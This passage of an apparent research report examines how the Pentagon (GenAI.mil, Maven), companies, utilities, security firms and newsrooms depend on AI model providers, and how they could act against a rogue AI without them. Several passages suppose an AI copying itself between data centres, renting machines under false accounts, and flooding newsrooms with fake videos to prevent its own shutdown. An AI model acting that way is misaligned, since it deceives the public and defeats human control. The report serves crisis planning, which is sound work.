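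Most of them seem to use it for ordinary staff work. Michael's example was an annual report to Congress, which he said takes five hours to draft with AI instead of 200 hours of staff time. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarising policy documents, reviewing contracts and writing compliance checklists. When ChatGPT joined the portal, Executive Gov mentioned that Northern Command, which is responsible for defending North America, might use it to coordinate disaster response and allocate resources. That use would be closer to a crisis, but the suggestion doesn't show that the command had started.

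Since March 2026, Pentagon staff have also been able to build their own agents with a Google tool that requires no programming. They made over 103,000 in less than five weeks, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026). Some of the most popular agents write drafts of after-action reports, which record the lessons of an operation, or staff estimates, which set out what an operation would require. Others describe images or analyse financial data.

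The agents mattered less than their number suggests. In mid-April staff ran about 180,000 agent sessions a week, an average of fewer than two per agent. A popular agent can account for thousands of sessions, so many of the others probably went unused. People are also supposed to review the drafts before submitting them.

Staff disagree about how useful the GenAI.mil portal is. One official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that team members must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another pays for Claude at home and does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This official complained that GenAI.mil doesn't connect to other software or work inside an email inbox, and claimed to be unable to build agents there.

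BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports similar disagreements among early users. Some praised the portal for its help with memos, slides and award nominations, while others worried about false answers and data leaks. The missing connections to other software frustrate staff, but they also limit dependence. If an assistant can't read incoming mail or start another program, a person has to move work in and out of it, and can take that work elsewhere when the assistant is down.

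The loss of experienced staff is a better reason to worry. Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, said that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation programme. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, he described a short-handed team that used GenAI.mil to finish a report for Congress and might well have missed the deadline without it. Offices that have shrunk since December 2025 may not be able to return to how they worked before.

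The portal could also become unreliable even if no provider withdraws. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told the conference where Mazol spoke that the department doesn't have enough computing capacity for the amount of AI now going into its software. A crisis would probably make the shortage worse, because many offices would want summaries and briefings at once.

### What a language model does inside Maven

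Maven Smart System is a map-based program that Palantir develops for the Pentagon. It grew out of a project that began in 2017 to label objects in drone video. Google helped at first but left in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took over. By March 2026, every combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a type of operation) was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) puts the number of users at more than 100,000 by September.

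Much of Maven works without a language model. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes the steps from data to a strike. The last column of this table contains inferences about what would happen if the language model disappeared and the rest of Maven kept running.

| Stage | What the software does | What people do | Without the language model |
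|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map | Choose what to examine | Continues |
| Detecting | Computer-vision models draw boxes around possible targets | Check the labels | Continues |
| Interpreting | A language model answers questions, searches documents, looks for patterns and suggests courses of action | Judge the answers and choose a plan | Staff search, read and compare for themselves |
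| Matching | An algorithm ranks the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel | Pick one and order the strike | Continues |
| Assessing | Sensors show the effect | Judge the damage | Continues |

The language model is therefore most useful between the detection of objects and the human review. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether vehicles have been gathering near a depot. Computer vision has already found thousands of vehicles in a month of images. The language model can take the question in plain English, pull out the relevant detections, compare them with intelligence reports and propose an explanation. The analyst then has to check the images and reports, and a commander decides whether to act.

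Palantir supplies language models to Maven through a layer called the Artificial Intelligence Platform. One tool lets staff ask questions about documents they upload, and another provides assistants that draw on an organisation's data. A third, Maven Logic, lets users build their own functions that call a language model. Staff also use a language model to look up the rules on sharing intelligence with foreign partners, a process known for being slow.

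Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) makes the best argument that the military doesn't depend on these models. CENTCOM is the US command for the Middle East. The article argues that Claude, then the language model in Maven, was an add-on that the system did not need. The parts that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model, and Claude mainly made them easier to use.

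Exercises by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps support this. In 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the Iraq war. Claude is very unlikely to explain that gain, because Palantir didn't announce that it was bringing Claude to classified networks until November 2024.

However, CSIS also cites a much higher estimate of what language models add. An anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it five times faster again. Even if that is right, a unit that lost its language model would still work ten times as fast as it did before Maven. It would struggle only if it had taken on more work than it could handle at that speed.

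Dependence is likely greatest where staff have built the model into a process. Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* reported in March 2026 that Maven contained prompts and workflows built with Claude, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software to replace Claude. If a unit uses a Maven Logic function to sort incoming reports before analysts see them, removing the model would hold up those reports until someone rerouted them.

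The military would find it much harder to do without Maven itself. According to Executive Gov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and he was finding new uses for it in logistics, force readiness and budgeting. Terrill (2026) reported in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application. The Marines stopped writing those reports by hand only recently, so they could go back to it, but commanders would have to agree on a format and a way to send them. The military therefore depends more on Palantir's software than on OpenAI or Google.

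The Pentagon plans to keep Maven long term. In March 2026 it ordered that the system become a "program of record", with stable funding and a regular place in the budget. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, the deputy defence secretary wanted to make AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone of our strategy".

### What officers decide, and what remains unconfirmed

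Pentagon policy requires people to select targets. Michael said in June that specialists develop target lists "independent of AI", and that AI helps them decide when to strike based on the weather and the position of friendly forces. This is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's demonstrations of Maven, in which the software detects a target and the user selects it. Michael may have meant only the lists that planners prepare in advance, not targets that appear during fighting.

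Based on conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026, Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that the company's software can automate parts of the targeting chain until a person only approves the target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground gave that approval through a phone or tablet. A commander who lost this system would need people to carry out the steps it had automated.

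Public evidence from real operations doesn't distinguish the language model's contribution from that of the rest of Maven. Defence officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. That is strong evidence that the military relies on Maven in combat, but most of Maven's contribution may have come from computer vision and data integration. News organisations have also reported that the military used Claude in that war and in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In early March, Reuters could not establish whether the military had used Maven in either operation. The officials' later statements confirm that it used Maven in the war with Iran, but Claude's role is still unclear.

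The same uncertainty applies to the worst known error of the war, a US missile strike that killed 175 people at a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the change. Defense One argues that Maven let planners move faster than they could check their information. Outdated data could have caused this mistake with or without a language model. An officer who sees only the finished map may have no reason to doubt it.

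### Who controls a model on a classified network

Maven's language models run on classified networks, where choosing a provider takes much longer than on GenAI.mil. Secret and top-secret work needs an "air-gapped" cloud, with no connection to outside systems, and Michael said that only the Pentagon can use it. The Pentagon doesn't necessarily run the machines, though. Claude, the first leading model to reach these networks, ran on a classified part of Amazon's cloud.

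CSIS reports that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now offers Grok to the military, agreed in 2026 to provide their technology on classified networks. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) lists these three plus Nvidia, Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. Edwards says all seven already operate at the classified levels of GenAI.mil, but in July the portal still offered only Gemini, for unclassified work. The list more likely shows which companies have permission to work on classified networks, and several may be on it mainly to provide hosting.

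An agreement also doesn't mean that staff are using the model. The best evidence of use concerns Maven. In October 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. According to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026), staff who build applications choose which model to use. Sankar has a commercial interest in saying this, because Palantir sells the software and the ability to switch models is one of its selling points, but Michael had already confirmed that Maven's users had ChatGPT and Grok.

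An air gap prevents a provider from reading users' questions, installing a new version or switching the model off over the internet. Somebody with a security clearance has to carry updates in. That could be a Pentagon technician, an engineer from Palantir or the cloud host, or one of the provider's own employees. Whoever does this work may also be able to read the model's records and stop the model. Accounts of the agreements, such as CSIS's, name the companies but not who can do these things, so it would be wrong to assume either that providers have no access or that they can shut down Maven whenever they like.

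A provider can influence its model even without a connection to it. It can limit permitted uses in the contract, as Anthropic tried to do, or refuse to supply newer versions. Its training also shapes how every copy of the model behaves. If OpenAI trains a model to refuse certain requests, a copy on an air-gapped network will probably refuse them too. That copy will probably also have any flaws that nobody noticed before installation.

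If a provider withdrew its support, the copy on a classified network could therefore keep running for some time, as long as the host cooperated. The Pentagon's departure from Anthropic is some evidence for this. In September 2026, about six months after the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk, Michael said that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, so some of it still ran on Claude. But the Pentagon was leaving at its own pace, and a hostile supplier would be less accommodating.

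The provider is probably closer to the system on GenAI.mil. OpenAI says that ChatGPT runs there in an authorised government cloud, and that it doesn't train its public models on the Pentagon's data. These promises protect the data but don't settle who can suspend the service. If it were suspended, an office with no second assistant would have to wait until it was restored.

Nemotron gives the Pentagon the most independence, because Nvidia can't take back an open-weight model. Planners would still need to test, before an emergency, whether it does a particular job well enough to serve as a replacement.

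Michael said that classified systems "take a lot of work to integrate on", so he couldn't easily "turn on a few other models" when Claude was the only one. A commander who loses a model may therefore wait months if no other is on the network, but perhaps only minutes if a second is already running and the unit has tested its prompts on it. The Pentagon intends to put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks and into its most restricted programmes, so having a second model ready will soon matter for more of its work.

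### Intelligence agencies and NATO

Intelligence agencies disclose much less about their tools. CSIS says parts of the US intelligence community use Maven, and until 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced Maven's computer-vision models. This is useful evidence about images and targeting, but there is little here about how the CIA or the National Security Agency would trace a cyberattack to a rogue AI system, or how much either would rely on a language model to do it.

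NATO bought its own version of Maven in March 2025 and, according to Janes, has installed it at its supreme headquarters in Belgium and at a joint command in Brunssum in the Netherlands. NATO said the system would use a range of AI applications, including large language models. Vice Admiral Morley was cautious about the results, saying, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us." Since NATO is still learning what the system can do, it is unlikely to have forgotten how to work without it.

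### Military functions without the models

GenAI.mil is mainly at the second step of the scale, where it is used for routine drafting and search. A few agents may have reached the third step, where a process stalls without them, but the portal's missing connections make that difficult. If GenAI.mil went down, officers could still issue orders, hold meetings and telephone a cloud operator. Coordination would suffer most, because headquarters would take longer to turn incoming reports into briefings.

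Maven's language models are at the second or third step, depending on whether staff only consult them or have built them into their workflow. The automated chain from sensor to weapon comes close to the fourth step, where software acts on its own, but a person still approves the target and much of the chain needs no language model. Putting a model on a classified network makes it harder for outsiders to interfere with and slower to replace, but doesn't change its step.

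Military action against an AI threat might involve few targets. Sankar says that before AI, 50 people needed two weeks to plan 1,000 strikes for a single day. Sending troops to occupy one data centre or cut its power would take far less planning, which staff could do with maps, radios and telephones. Military action would be much harder in RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario, where dangerous machines and captured factories are spread around the world. Commanders might then need to find and rank hundreds of targets quickly, which is what Maven is for.

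Maven would be less useful for detecting the threat. Its computer-vision models find vehicles and buildings, and could detect robots gathering outside a factory, but not an AI system copying itself between data centres. The armed forces would need network monitoring and reports from the companies involved to detect that. The president and commanders could also decide to use force without a language model, though their briefing might be less detailed.

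Attribution is the function most likely to suffer. Officials say that Maven processes about six million pages of text a day. Reading them at a page a minute would take 12,500 people working eight-hour days. Analysts didn't read everything before Maven, and without it they could concentrate on the most promising reports. But if an obscure document held the clue to whether an attack came from China or a rogue agent, they would be less likely to find it in time.

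Without Maven's language model, officials would also take longer to work out which evidence they could show to other countries. For close allies, they could use the slower process that the model is meant to speed up. If the United States needed China's help within hours, the president could order the evidence released without waiting for that process.

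## AI assistants in the companies that run networks, infrastructure and news

Companies would carry out much of the response to an AI threat. They would isolate networks, fix software flaws, keep power and payments running, and inform the public. Troops can occupy a data centre, but it usually belongs to a company whose engineers know how to shut it down safely.

These companies could also be the victims. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, which relays an Axios report, describes executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies privately discussing the aftermath of a possible cyberattack that disrupts finance, the internet, electricity or water. Several insiders believed a major incident could occur within six to twelve months. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had similar worries. Smith and colleagues list more resilient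 infrastructure among their three main priorities.

### What RAND's players wanted from companies and governments

RAND has also run a scenario called Business and Civil Society. RAND's *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (2026) combines the results with those of an Economic Crisis scenario and covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026. A typical game lasted two hours and had ten to sixteen players, including former officials, business leaders and researchers from the United States, Europe and Asia.

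Players repeatedly worried that a few companies controlling very powerful AI could resist oversight and capture the political process. The report recommends that governments learn to evaluate advanced models themselves instead of relying on what AI labs report. It also calls for playbooks for dealing with dominant AI firms, from routine information-sharing to emergency intervention.

A telecoms operator could use such a playbook too. If a government ordered it to disconnect an AI company that also supplied the operator's software, the operator would need to know what else would stop working. The games are weaker evidence on that point because the published findings combine two scenarios and mostly concern jobs, taxes and corporate power. They show that experienced people fear a powerful supplier, but do not show how long a company could work without one.

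*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) draws on interviews, published research and five RAND exercises to set out what companies could do under existing law. It recommends that cloud operators and other high-risk users of AI have staff responsible for AI risk and a formal way to raise the alarm. Smaller users could start by naming a responsible executive, listing where they use AI and writing procedures for people to override it. A company that has done this can apply the removal test fairly easily, because it knows which tasks would stop and who would take them over.

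### How many companies use AI

The best figures on AI use by American companies come from a regular Census Bureau survey, which asks whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% did from December 2025 to May 2026. A Bureau of Economic Analysis paper covered by TechInformed puts the share at just over 21% in the second quarter of 2026. The two sources differ slightly for April and May, but both indicate that about one firm in five uses AI.

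Much of the apparent doubling from 2025 is probably due to a change in the survey question. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that around 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched the plan. In November, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and started asking about any business function, so a builder whose office manager drafts emails with ChatGPT could now answer yes.

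Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that these firms employed 32% of the workforce. The 32% includes all their employees, whether or not they used AI themselves. The paper also found that 57% of the firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions, and that sales was among the most common functions.

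The consultancy McKinsey reports much higher adoption. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people in May and June, and nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. At least 595 respondents worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, which are rare in the economy. Many respondents were senior executives, who may know more about what their company has bought than about what its staff do with it.

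| Group | Share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| All US firms, December 2025 to May 2026 | 17–20% | Used AI in the past two weeks |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | 37% | The same |
| Very large US firms in information, professional services and finance | 50–60% | Used AI in at least one function |
| McKinsey respondents, revenue above $1 billion | 40% | Scaling up agents in at least one function |
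| McKinsey respondents, smaller organisations | 22% | The same |

The 40% for large organisations was up from 27% a year earlier, while the share for smaller ones didn't change. Companies most often scaled agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. IT matters most here because the department using these agents would also have to find a rogue agent on the company's network and disconnect it.

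Only 37% of respondents said that AI had affected their organisation's earnings before interest and tax at all, about the same as in 2025. This is some evidence that dependence is shallow, since a company that had rebuilt its main operations around AI would probably see a difference in its accounts. It isn't conclusive, because a model that ranks security alerts may save no money and still be hard to remove.

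Companies have also cut fewer jobs than they expected. In the 2025 survey, 32% of respondents predicted that AI would reduce their workforce over the following year, but only about half that share reported a reduction in 2026. Many of the people who did the work without AI are therefore probably still there. This may not last, because 39% expect cuts in the coming year.

### Why seats sold do not show dependence

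Microsoft 365 Copilot puts an AI assistant inside Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Microsoft sells it by the seat, a licence for one person. It had 15 million paid seats in January 2026. Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported 20 million in April, and Law (2026) reported more than 30 million at the end of July. Volkswagen is deploying 300,000 seats.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) reports that employers pay for Microsoft's ordinary office software for more than 450 million people. If that number hasn't changed much since January, only about one in fifteen of those people has Copilot.

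Employers may buy Copilot seats long before staff rely on them, and some seats may belong to people who rarely open the software. Many employers pay 20% to 40% less than the list price of $30 a month, according to Directions on Microsoft, and Microsoft also sells Copilot in a bundle with security software.

Active use would be a better measure, but Microsoft publishes the growth in active use without the total. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that daily users rose nearly 50% in the quarter to September and more than fivefold in a year. That growth could have started from a small number of users.

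Even an AI assistant that staff use every day can be easy to give up. In a trial by Britain's tax authority, staff estimated that Copilot saved them about an hour a week, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits* (2026). Only 45% of those randomly given a licence answered the survey, and people who liked the tool may have been more willing to reply. Losing an hour per person per week will hardly affect an office during a two-day emergency, unless all the saved time was in one urgent job.

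Counts of agents have the same weakness. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said the company's Agent 365 software manages more than 50 million agents, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. But Microsoft charges only about $1 a month, before usage charges, for the account, mailbox and storage of one of its new Autopilot agents, so a company has little reason to delete an agent that nobody uses. Althoff also said AI adoption was still early in core processes such as supply chains. That fits the surveys, though he was speaking to investors, who may have heard it as a promise of growth.

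In November 2026, an outage disrupted Copilot, Outlook and Microsoft's email system, Exchange, for about 24 hours. Althoff blamed weaknesses in the company's network and said that neither a cyberattack nor AI had caused the failure. The outage affected customers in Europe and Asia more than those in the United States, where service returned before the stock market opened the next day.

Losing email was probably the larger problem for most of them. A company that planned to use email if Copilot failed would have lost both, so a good fallback has to use a different network as well as a different model. Microsoft now wants its engineers to restore service worldwide within an hour, according to Observer. That would be a large improvement, but an attack that spreads in minutes would still leave customers without email when they most needed it.

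### Cloud and telecoms operators

According to Tinkoff and colleagues, companies in technology and in media and telecoms are the most likely to report scaling up agents. Technology companies use them especially in software engineering. More than half of very large firms use AI in the Census category "information", which includes telecoms, data hosting, publishing and broadcasting.

Cloud operators are unlikely to need an AI assistant to shut down machines. The control software for their data centres records which customer rents each machine and can start or stop it. Once an engineer knows which machines to stop, they can do it with an ordinary command, and if the control software fails, somebody in the building can cut the power.

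Finding the machines a rogue agent is using could take much longer, because the agent might rent them through hundreds of accounts with false names and stolen cards. Staff would have to compare payments, network traffic and activity records to see which accounts belonged together. An assistant that can search all of these at once could save hours, and staff without it would have to write the searches themselves. They might instead suspend every suspicious account, which is faster but also cuts off innocent customers.

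Telecoms engineers isolate part of a network by changing the instructions on its routers, the machines that direct traffic. They can do this with prepared scripts that don't use a language model. Deciding where to cut is harder, because the same cables may carry both a rogue agent's traffic and emergency calls. An operator can make much of that decision in advance by mapping which connections it must keep.

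Coding agents could weaken these skills over time. If an agent writes most changes to a network's software, fewer engineers may understand the system well enough to repair it without help. Staff cuts would add to the problem. Observer reports that Microsoft offered voluntary buyouts to about 60,000 employees in October 2026, as its AI spending rose. Those who accept may include people who remember how to recover a service by hand.

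It is also hard to tell which provider's model a company is using. Copilot can draw on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Microsoft trains some of its own. Millward reports that 90% of Copilot queries used a mode that chooses a model automatically. If one provider failed, Copilot might send the question to another provider's model. Customers would still need Microsoft's service to be working, and they may not know which of their tasks the substitute does badly.

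### Electricity, water and payments

Utilities have to make some decisions much faster than a chatbot can answer. When a fault sends too much current through a power line, a protective relay opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second. Relays follow fixed settings and need no language model. Grid operators balance supply and demand with specialised control software, and they can telephone power stations and field crews if part of it fails.

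Assistants are better suited to support work outside the control room, such as searching repair manuals, scheduling crews and writing notices to customers. Losing them would slow repairs after a large attack, when a utility might have hundreds of damaged sites and too few experienced engineers. The Census question doesn't separate this support work from use in the control room, since a utility counts as an AI user even if only its billing department uses a chatbot.

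Energy companies may be becoming dependent on coding agents in a less visible way. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of all respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents. Energy and materials companies, a group broader than utilities, were among those that did so most often. Like the software that government staff wrote with AI, these programs should keep running without the coding agent. But the company has no vendor to call when a program breaks, and may need the same agent to repair it.

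A utility can avoid some of this by running its own small model. According to MarketBeat, Microsoft worked with Alaska Airlines on a model trained on aircraft repair codes and maintenance information, and the airline owns the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Althoff claimed it gave better results than frontier models at a lower cost. He was promoting Microsoft's service, so the comparison needs independent confirmation. A utility with a similar model for its transformers could keep using it after a dispute with the supplier, if it also had machines to run it on.

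To respond to an AI threat, a utility might have to cut power to a data centre while keeping a nearby hospital supplied. Engineers can open the right breakers remotely or send a crew to do it. But data centres usually have backup generators, so if the owner refused to shut one down, it could keep running until its fuel ran out. To stop it sooner, someone would have to enter the building, and an AI assistant would be of little help with that.

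Payment systems likewise process transfers with conventional software, so losing an AI assistant would probably not stop card payments. Banks use AI widely in other work, and very large finance firms are in the group where 50% to 60% report using it. Without an assistant, banks would have more trouble investigating thousands of suspicious transfers at once, because they would need either enough staff to review them or a rule for delaying the riskiest.

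### Security firms

Companies often pay outside security firms to watch their networks for intrusions, work out who was responsible and help remove the attacker. If a security firm depends on an AI supplier, its customers can end up depending on that supplier too. Security firms have the strongest reason to use AI agents, because the attackers may also be using them.

Some new products do several of these jobs. According to Althoff, Microsoft's Perception uses AI agents to simulate attacks, defend against them and help fix the weaknesses they find. It became generally available only in November 2026, so few customers can have lost the ability to work without it. If agents like these start blocking attacks without approval, they will reach the fourth step of the scale, where software acts on its own.

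The removal test is hardest to pass for alert sorting. Suppose a security firm receives 6,000 alerts a day and a language model dismisses 95% of them as harmless. Five analysts share the remaining 300, so each has eight minutes per alert in an eight-hour day. Without the model, each analyst has 1,200 alerts and 24 seconds for each. The sensors on customers' machines still work and the analysts are just as skilled, but they no longer have time to investigate properly.

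They would need a cruder filter, such as looking only at alerts from the most important servers. A firm could switch back to its old filtering rules in minutes, though it would miss more, but if it had deleted them it would have to write new ones during the attack. A firm could also move to another provider's model if it had already tested one.

Investigators may depend on AI companies to attribute an attack even when they use no AI themselves. After attacks on South Korean financial organisations, including reported breaches at two banks, the security firm CrowdStrike alleged that a hacker from China had used AI tools to steal customers' data. Some of the models were Chinese. NDTV reported that the attacker also asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for help finding places to sell the data. Anthropic probably has the best records of those requests. If an AI company were itself under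 suspicion, investigators would need such records from it, and it would have a reason to withhold them.

An administrator can still disconnect a machine, disable an account or block an address from an ordinary control panel, without an AI assistant. These steps work well against an intruder in one office, but a security firm would probably have to automate them if many agents attacked thousands of customers at once. Simple rules such as "disconnect any machine that contacts this address" could automate some of the steps without a language model.

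### News organisations

News organisations matter in responding to an AI threat because people may not believe a government or an AI company with a stake in the outcome. Cibralic and colleagues want trusted groups outside government to provide credible information about AI risks. During an attack, reporters might also be the first to connect incidents that different companies had each treated as a technical fault.

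Adoption figures are a poor guide to what newsrooms would lose without AI. McKinsey combines media with telecoms, and only 79 respondents from the two industries answered its question about agents. The Census category mixes newspapers with software publishers and data hosts. A publisher whose advertising department wrote sales copy with AI would count as a user even if its reporters never used it.

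Most newsroom tasks that suit an assistant can also be done without one. A reporter can listen to a recording instead of searching an AI transcript, or ask a colleague to translate a statement. Editors can write their own headlines. This takes longer, and a small newsroom might cover fewer stories, but it could still publish an evacuation order within minutes. But a website that used an agent to select and publish stories automatically would publish nothing new until an editor took over.

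Newsrooms could find it harder to check facts if an AI system trying to prevent its own shutdown flooded them with fake videos of officials cancelling it. Many fakes would be too good to judge by eye, and detection software would help only if editors trusted its maker. Editors could call the official on a number they already had, or send a reporter to the official's office. Broadcasters and governments would have to exchange those numbers before an attack.

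An AI provider can also affect what the public hears without supplying a newsroom. Someone who asks a chatbot for the news gets the provider's summary, which could leave out an official instruction to turn off certain machines, or repeat the instruction after officials had changed it. Broadcasters can reach people directly by radio and television, as long as they have power and a working transmitter.

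## How far these institutions share the same suppliers

OpenAI sells models to every kind of institution described so far, and Google, Anthropic and xAI each sell to several. Despite this large overlap, having several providers is much safer than having one if they fail at different times. Competing assistants could still fail together if they run in the same data centre, reach users through the same integrator, or make the same mistakes.

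### Who supplies whom

In this table, "confirmed" covers what suppliers, customers or news reports have stated, and "probably" marks an inference.

| Institution | Model provider | Cloud host | Integrator | Chip maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | Confirmed: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Microsoft | Probably Google for Gemini and Microsoft for Copilot; otherwise unknown | Confirmed: contractors in most deployed uses; largest unknown | Unknown |
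| GenAI.mil | Confirmed: Google, OpenAI, xAI | Probably Google for Gemini; a government cloud of unknown ownership for ChatGPT; unknown for Grok | Unknown | Unknown |
| US classified networks | Confirmed in Maven: OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia | Confirmed: agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle; which one runs which model is unknown | Confirmed for Maven: Palantir | Unknown |
| Allied governments | Confirmed for cyber defence: OpenAI; unknown for NATO's Maven | Unknown | Confirmed for NATO's Maven: Palantir | Unknown |
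| Large companies | Confirmed: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft | Confirmed for Claude: agreements with Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX; otherwise mostly unknown | Confirmed for Copilot: Microsoft; otherwise varies | Confirmed for Claude: Nvidia, Google, Amazon; otherwise mostly unknown |

The same names recur in the provider column, and Palantir serves both the Pentagon and NATO. Much less is public about which hosts and chips these institutions use. In a sudden crisis, the missing information about hosts matters more, because a host can stop a model within minutes, whereas a chip maker can't normally switch off chips it has already sold. Chips would matter if a flaw in them, or in the software that runs them, affected several models at once.

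### Where institutions have a real choice

Since August 2026, GenAI.mil's users have had three assistants instead of one. All three are approved for sensitive unclassified material, so someone who can't reach Gemini should be able to open ChatGPT without new permission. The Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* says staff can now get "a first, second and third opinion".

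Lock-in could still make switching hard, as it could for civilian agencies. For example, MeriTalk reports that Grok has reusable "playbooks" for storing an organisation's know-how. An office that moved to ChatGPT in an emergency would probably have to work without them.

The Pentagon has more choice on its classified networks too. Michael, its chief technology officer, told reporters that it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model", according to Vincent. He worried more about being stuck with a provider that fell behind its competitors than about an outage. He also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

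However, the Pentagon has fewer AI suppliers to choose from than its eight classified-network agreements suggest. It announced these in May 2026 under its newer name, the War Department. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computers that models run on as well as models of their own, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, had not yet released a model. The other four companies are the providers whose models Palantir says the Pentagon is using.

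Maven's users get all four models through Palantir. If Palantir's software failed, analysts could lose access to all of them at once, even though the models still worked. Adding a fifth provider to Maven would not prevent this.

Many large companies also use several providers. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes a survey of 100 chief information officers by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Of their companies, 81% used three or more model families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies, in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both.

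Even so, a company with two providers may not be ready to switch between them. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on a survey by the news site VentureBeat. Of 45 companies that had Anthropic's agent platform, only 17 made it the main one they built on, compared with 52 of 75 for OpenAI's. Companies put their instructions, permissions and connections into the main platform, so they may have little more than an account with the other provider. Switching seems uncommon. The National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* reports that in mid-2025 only 11% of teams told Menlo Ventures, another venture capital firm, that they had changed providers.

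### How concentrated the market is

Economists measure concentration by squaring each supplier's share of a market and adding the results. The total is 1 for a single supplier and 0.25 for four suppliers with equal shares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same concentration.

The measure can be calculated only for companies, because it needs published shares and the Pentagon and GSA have given totals for users or access without breaking them down by model. One set of company shares comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on business spending. The ranges in the table allow for the small suppliers that each source leaves out.

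| Source | What it counts | Largest shares | Sum of squares | Equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic | Spending on direct access to models | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | 0.41 | 2.4–2.5 |
| a16z, an investor in OpenAI | Executives' forecast of model spending in 2026 | OpenAI 53%, Anthropic 18%, Google 18% | 0.35–0.36 | 2.8–2.9 |
| Marshall, writing for VentureBeat | Companies' main agent platform | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 0.18–0.21 | 4.7–5.6 |

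Each investor ranks the company it has backed first, so neither ranking is a good basis for saying which provider is most widely used. The rankings don't prove bias, because the investors counted different kinds of spending and a16z's market-share figures are forecasts. Both sets of figures show similar concentration, whichever company leads.

VentureBeat's count covers only 162 companies, but it is more relevant to a crisis because it counts users instead of spending. Spending figures give too much weight to expensive models. In Menlo's figures, for example, open-source models account for 4% of spending but 19% of usage.

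Menlo's figures show concentration rising quickly. The squares of the shares it gives for a year earlier (40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google) add up to only about 0.28. If the trend is real, the failure of one provider would now disrupt more companies at once than it would have in 2025.

### The chance that every provider fails at once

The concentration measure treats Claude and Grok as separate even if the same power cut would stop both. Reliability engineers handle this with a simple formula:

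P = bp + ((1 − b)p)^n

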